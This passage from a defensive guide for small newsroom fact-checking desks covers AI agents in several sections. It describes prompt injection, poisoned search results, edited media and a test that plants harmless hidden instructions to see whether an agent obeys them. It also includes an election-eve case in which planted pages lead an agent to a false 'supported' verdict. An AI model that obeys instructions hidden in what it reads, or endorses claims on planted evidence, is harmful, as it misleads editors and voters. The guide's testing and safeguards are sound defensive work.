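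A second list should cover the newsroom's data, including published articles, unpublished drafts and anything that could identify a source. Comparing the two lists often reveals an easy improvement, such as limiting a transcription tool to the one interview it needs when it can currently open them all.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest ranking an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Reversibility is a good first criterion for a newsroom.

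| Harm | Can the newsroom undo it? | First control |
|---|---|---|
| A source's identity leaks | No | Keep source material out of outside services |
| A false verdict appears the night before a vote | Only partly, because some people will vote before they see the correction | An independent check and a named editor |
| An intruder alters an old fact-check | Yes, once somebody notices | Separate publishing accounts and regular comparison with a saved copy |
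| Junk messages use up the budget | Mostly | A spending limit and a quota for each sender |
| The tool stops working | Yes | A manual routine that staff have practised |

The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this advice rules out letting an agent decide whether an election claim is true. A news desk can still use an agent to collect evidence for a person to judge, although poisoned search results can mislead that person too.

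### Choose a supplier

A supplier's contract matters almost as much as its accuracy. The most useful terms are:

- notice before the model changes, with the option of staying on the old version for a few weeks
- limits on how long the supplier keeps the newsroom's material, who can read it and whether it trains models on it
- a deadline, such as 24 hours, for reporting a break-in, and notice of any legal demand for the newsroom's data unless the law forbids it
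- permission to run attacks against the newsroom's own account, since standard terms may prohibit attempts to get past safeguards
- a list of subcontractors and software components
- a way to export verdicts and logs, and to have the supplier delete its copies when the contract ends.

When attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a newsroom with a component list for its fact-checking tool could have found out in minutes whether the tool used that package.

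Small desks can rarely negotiate with a large AI company, but they can compare standard business terms before choosing one, or buy through a partner with more bargaining power. A desk that can't get notice of model changes has to test more often.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. David C, the NCSC technical director who wrote it, thinks the risk may never go away completely and that language models are therefore unsuitable for some systems. A supplier that reports how often attacks on its product succeed and explains how it tested this is more believable than one that promises complete protection.

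### Limit access

David C recommends that when a model processes material from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule that came out of a discussion between two developers. A stranger who writes to the tip line can't read the newsroom's drafts or publish on its website, so an agent that opens the stranger's message shouldn't be able to either.

News organisations should use separate agents for reading files and searching the web, and neither should be able to publish. Each agent should have its own access key, so staff can cancel a stolen one without shutting everything down. People should decide in advance which actions need approval, and ordinary software should enforce that decision. If the agent decides when to ask for approval, a hidden instruction can make it skip that step.

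Passkeys and hardware security keys are the best protection for staff accounts on email, hosting and the publishing system. They work only on the genuine site, so a fake login page can't collect them.

### Test before relying on the tool

To test a tool under attack, a newsroom can start with about 50 past claims whose verdicts it is sure of, half of them true and half false. If possible, each should come with a picture or video. The desk then prepares four versions of each claim:

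1. The original post.
2. A reworded post, after a person has confirmed that its meaning hasn't changed.
3. The original post with a few false pages added to the search results. These pages belong in a private copy of the results, since other people could find them on the open web.
4. The original post with an edited picture or video. Some edits should be ordinary cropping and compression, and others should be attempts to fool the detector. The set needs both genuine and AI-made files, so that it also measures false alarms.

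When testing a fact-checking tool, the desk should remove existing fact-checks, including its own, from the search results so that the tool can't copy the answer. It should also add a few documents with harmless hidden instructions, such as a request to mention a particular colour, to see whether the agent that reads them obeys.

Each kind of attack needs a separate error rate. Suppose the results are as follows.

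| Version | Wrong verdicts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 of 50 | 6% |
| Reworded | 7 of 50 | 14% |
| Planted evidence | 22 of 50 | 44% |
| Edited media | 8 of 50 | 16% |
| All versions | 40 of 200 | 20% |

Planted evidence fooled the tool almost half the time, which the combined rate of 20% does not show. The desk should also count false claims endorsed, true claims rejected and missing verdicts separately, because they do different kinds of harm.

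Testing a tool on 50 claims can reveal a serious weakness, but it can't prove that the tool is safe. A tool with a true error rate of 6% would get all 50 right about one time in 22 (0.94<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.045). Tests that use fixed attacks also understate what a persistent attacker can do, as the browser-agent experiments showed. A newsroom can supplement them by giving a colleague an afternoon to try to get a single false claim endorsed, and recording how many attempts it takes.

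The desk should repeat the whole test after every model update and compare the results claim by claim, because two versions might make the same number of mistakes on the reworded claims but get different ones wrong. Running each claim three times helps separate a real change from ordinary variation in a model's answers. Replacing some of the claims every few months is also worthwhile, because newer models may have learned the old ones from published articles.

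The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend introducing agents in phases. A desk could run the tool alongside its normal work for a month and hide the results until the fact-checker has finished. The desk would then know how often the tool was wrong on the desk's own material and how often it found something the staff had missed.

### How much human review can catch

Nearly all of this guidance relies on a person to approve the output, but attackers can target that person too. Microsoft's summary of OWASP's list of risks for AI agents includes the abuse of users' trust to obtain unsafe approvals.

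*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), published before agents became common, found that people accepted AI mistakes in fact-checking. Two experiments from 2026 show that whether reviewers accept such mistakes depends heavily on what they see.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), Irons, Cooper and colleagues asked 162 members of the public to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw an AI's explanation of the answer.

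| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Correct answers rejected (estimate) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The estimates in the last two rows follow from the accuracy and acceptance rates, if exactly 30% of each group's answers were wrong. Let *c* be the share of correct answers that people accepted and *w* the share of wrong ones. For the group with AI explanations,

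0.7*c* + 0.3*w* = 0.865 (answers accepted)

0.7*c* + 0.3(1 − *w*) = 0.808 (answers judged correctly)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.6*w* − 0.3 = 0.057, so *w* is about 0.6.

The group with AI explanations was much worse at catching errors. The difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant, because most answers were correct and people who accept nearly everything will usually be right. A newsroom that measures only its reviewers' overall accuracy could easily miss how poorly they catch errors.

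The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of an ordinary explanation, because Irons and colleagues told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, and participants believed that a second AI was checking the first. The setup still resembles a poisoned system fairly well, since a poisoned system also gives convincing reasons for a wrong verdict. The experiment didn't include professional fact-checkers, who would probably do better than members of the public with no stake in the result.

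Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested a task closer to fact-checking. They gave 208 online workers eight claims, each with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two evidence documents. Some participants also saw a written explanation. Participants could use the verdict or say the claim needed more research.

Participants used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. Written explanations made no significant difference to these rates, a more encouraging result than the other experiment's. Easy access to the evidence may be the reason, since participants reported using it more than anything else on the screen. But explanations did make people less thorough. Without one, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% to 57% with one.

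Neither experiment included planted evidence. A careful reviewer can catch a system that misreads a genuine document by comparing the document with the verdict. After a successful poisoning attack, the planted document supports the false verdict, so reading the evidence makes the verdict look stronger. Warren and colleagues also removed the names of the sources, and some participants treated statistics, which an attacker can easily invent, as a sign of credibility.

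A reviewer needs evidence beyond what the AI tool selects. The simplest way to get it is to search independently for ten minutes before looking at the tool's verdict. In a similar technique, which researchers call "cognitive forcing", people must make their own prediction before they see the machine's. The independent search takes extra time, so a small desk might reserve it for claims that could affect an election or someone's safety or reputation.

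Showing arguments for and against a claim may also help. Irons and colleagues note that this has shown promise in other studies, though it doesn't eliminate over-reliance. It would protect less against planted evidence if both arguments came from the same poisoned search results.

A newsroom can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by occasionally adding verdicts it knows are wrong to their queue, with the reviewers' agreement and a safeguard against publishing those verdicts. If reviewers catch only six out of ten, the editor knows that one approval isn't enough for a sensitive claim.

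### One case, from receipt to publication

Suppose a fact-checking desk of four people receives an email at 6 pm on the eve of an election. An unknown sender has attached a 40-second video and a six-page memo. In the video, an election official tells polling staff to turn away anyone who has recently moved house, and the memo contains the same order. The sender urges the desk to publish tonight, before people lose their votes.

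The journalist on duty saves the email and both files unchanged, records a cryptographic hash of each, and works only on copies. The desk can later use the hashes to show that nobody has altered the originals.

The memo then goes through Dangerzone, a free program from the Freedom of the Press Foundation. It opens the document in a sealed part of the computer without internet access, turns each page into a picture and builds a new PDF from the pictures. This should remove malicious code and any text that is invisible on the page. An instruction in small but visible print would survive. The process also removes the file's metadata, which is another reason to keep the original.

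A language model with no access to the internet or other files lists the names, dates and claims in the memo. If the model reports an instruction aimed at AI systems, the desk should treat the memo with suspicion and have a person read it.

Next, the editor decides what the desk may send to outside services. The sender could be a frightened employee of the election office, so the desk won't upload the memo or the video's audio. It runs an image search on two still frames and finds no matches. It also runs a detector on its own computer, which rates the video as probably genuine. The file has no provenance record, but that doesn't show whether the video is genuine or fake.

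A second agent searches the web, using queries the journalist wrote without copying any sentences from the memo. It finds three local news sites reporting the order and returns "supported". The software saves a copy of every page it opened, in case the pages change overnight. The journalist reads the copies and finds that all three sites rely on one anonymous post from that afternoon, so they count as a single source.

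The journalist now looks for the original and finds it on the election office's video channel. The clip comes from the middle of a 50-minute training session from two weeks earlier, where the official was reading out an example of a mistake staff must avoid. The detector was right that the footage was genuine, but someone had cut out the context.

The desk still needs a second method that doesn't depend on a web search. A colleague phones the election office, using the number on the desk's printed contact list instead of the one in the memo. The duty officer says that people who have moved can vote, and that the memo's reference number belongs to a notice about parking. The colleague then confirms the rule in the election law.

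Finally, a named editor reads a one-page note with the evidence on each side, the open questions, such as who made the memo, and the AI's verdict at the bottom. The post already has 200,000 views, so the editor decides to publish, using a personal account protected by a security key. The agents have no publishing account that an attacker could misuse.

If nobody had answered the phone and the longer video hadn't turned up, the desk should not have published a verdict just because voting was about to start. It could have explained the official voting rules and said it couldn't confirm the order. The sender's deadline is a reason for caution, since rushing people is a good way to make them skip checks.

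### Publish the evidence, but not the search settings

A full justification can help an attacker plan the next attack, but the Fact2Fiction and ADMIT experiments suggest that hiding it gives limited protection. Hiding it would also make mistakes harder for readers to find. Fact-checkers who follow the IFCN's code have to show their sources anyway, except where naming one would endanger someone.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the evidence and the reasoning but keep the details of how the tool works private. In the election case, readers need the link to the full training video, the relevant law and an account of the phone call, but not the agent's search queries, its list of trusted websites or its filter thresholds.

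A public tool that gives instant verdicts carries more risk than a finished article, because an attacker can use it to test one wording after another. Such a tool should limit repeated checks of similar claims and send sensitive claims to a person for review. It should still show its sources so that readers have a chance to spot a planted page.

### Keep useful logs

Newsrooms should keep a log of each check because, after an attack, they will need to know what the tool read and why it reached its verdict. The log should include the original claim, the search queries, copies of the retrieved pages, the model version, the verdict, and the name of the person who approved or changed it. Links alone aren't enough, because an attacker can alter or delete the pages. AI agents should not be able to edit the log.

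David C suggests watching for failed attempts to use a tool or outside service, since attackers often need several tries to refine an attack. A fact-checking desk has other warning signs to look for:

- several new websites supporting the same claim
- a sudden rise in refusals or spending
- verdicts that change when nothing new has happened
- an agent that opens pages unrelated to its task.

Running ten claims with known answers every week can also reveal a silent model update.

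Newsrooms should adapt the agencies' advice on logging. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend comprehensive records of prompts, tool use and decisions, which makes sense for a power company, but in a newsroom those records could reveal a source to an intruder or a court. It is better to keep detailed logs for public claims and minimal ones for confidential material, store them separately, and delete both on a fixed schedule. The newsroom should get legal advice on that schedule before anyone demands the records, because deleting them after a demand may be illegal.

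### When an attack succeeds

Suppose the desk had accepted the agent's verdict at 7 pm, published that the order was real, and discovered the full training video at 9 pm. Its first duty would be to the voters, so it should immediately correct the article, with a note at the top saying plainly that people who have moved can vote. It should also correct its social media posts and tell any partners who republished the story.

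The false verdict may remain in data that readers don't see. Many fact-checkers add ClaimReview to their articles, a set of labels that lets search engines and other software read a verdict automatically. If the desk corrects only the visible article, another organisation's tool may keep using the old label. The desk also needs to correct its own claim-matching database, or the database will attach the false verdict to new copies of the video.

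Meanwhile, a second person should stop the tool and save its logs. If there is any sign of a break-in, they should also cancel the tool's access keys and change passwords from a computer the intruder hasn't touched. A newsroom can avoid Binance's delay by writing down who can cancel each account and practising the response once or twice a year.

Next, staff can find other affected verdicts by searching the logs for the three fake news sites and rechecking by hand every claim for which the agent used them. If the model or its settings have changed, staff should return to the last version that passed the tests. They should then add the attack to the test set and keep the tool off until it passes.

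The correction should explain that planted websites misled the desk, because readers deserve to know how the mistake happened. Until the desk has fixed the weakness, it can leave out details that would help someone repeat the attack.

Fact-checking has to continue while the tool is off. A manual fallback needs an offline list of phone numbers for election offices, hospitals, police and trusted specialists, along with a short checklist and access to the archive of past fact-checks. Staff will check fewer claims, so the editor should decide beforehand which kinds come first. Working without the tool for half a day every few months keeps staff practised at checking claims manually and shows which numbers are out of date.

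### Priorities for a desk with no security staff

A team of four can't do all of this at once. A sensible order is:

1. Put passkeys or security keys on email, publishing and hosting accounts, and turn on automatic updates.
2. Agree on what nobody may upload to an outside service, starting with anything that could identify a source.
3. Remove publishing rights from every AI tool, and put a spending limit on every access key.
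4. Require an independent search and a named editor for any verdict that could affect a vote, someone's safety or someone's reputation.
5. Print the contact list and practise a day without the tool.
6. Build a small test set, even if it has only 20 claims, and run it after every update.

The first three steps may take only a day or two and need little specialist knowledge. The fourth takes time for every important claim, but it is the main protection against planted evidence, which access limits can't stop. Access Now, a digital rights group, runs a free security helpline for journalists and civil society groups, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation trains newsrooms. It's best to contact them before an election, when there is still time to fix the problems they find.
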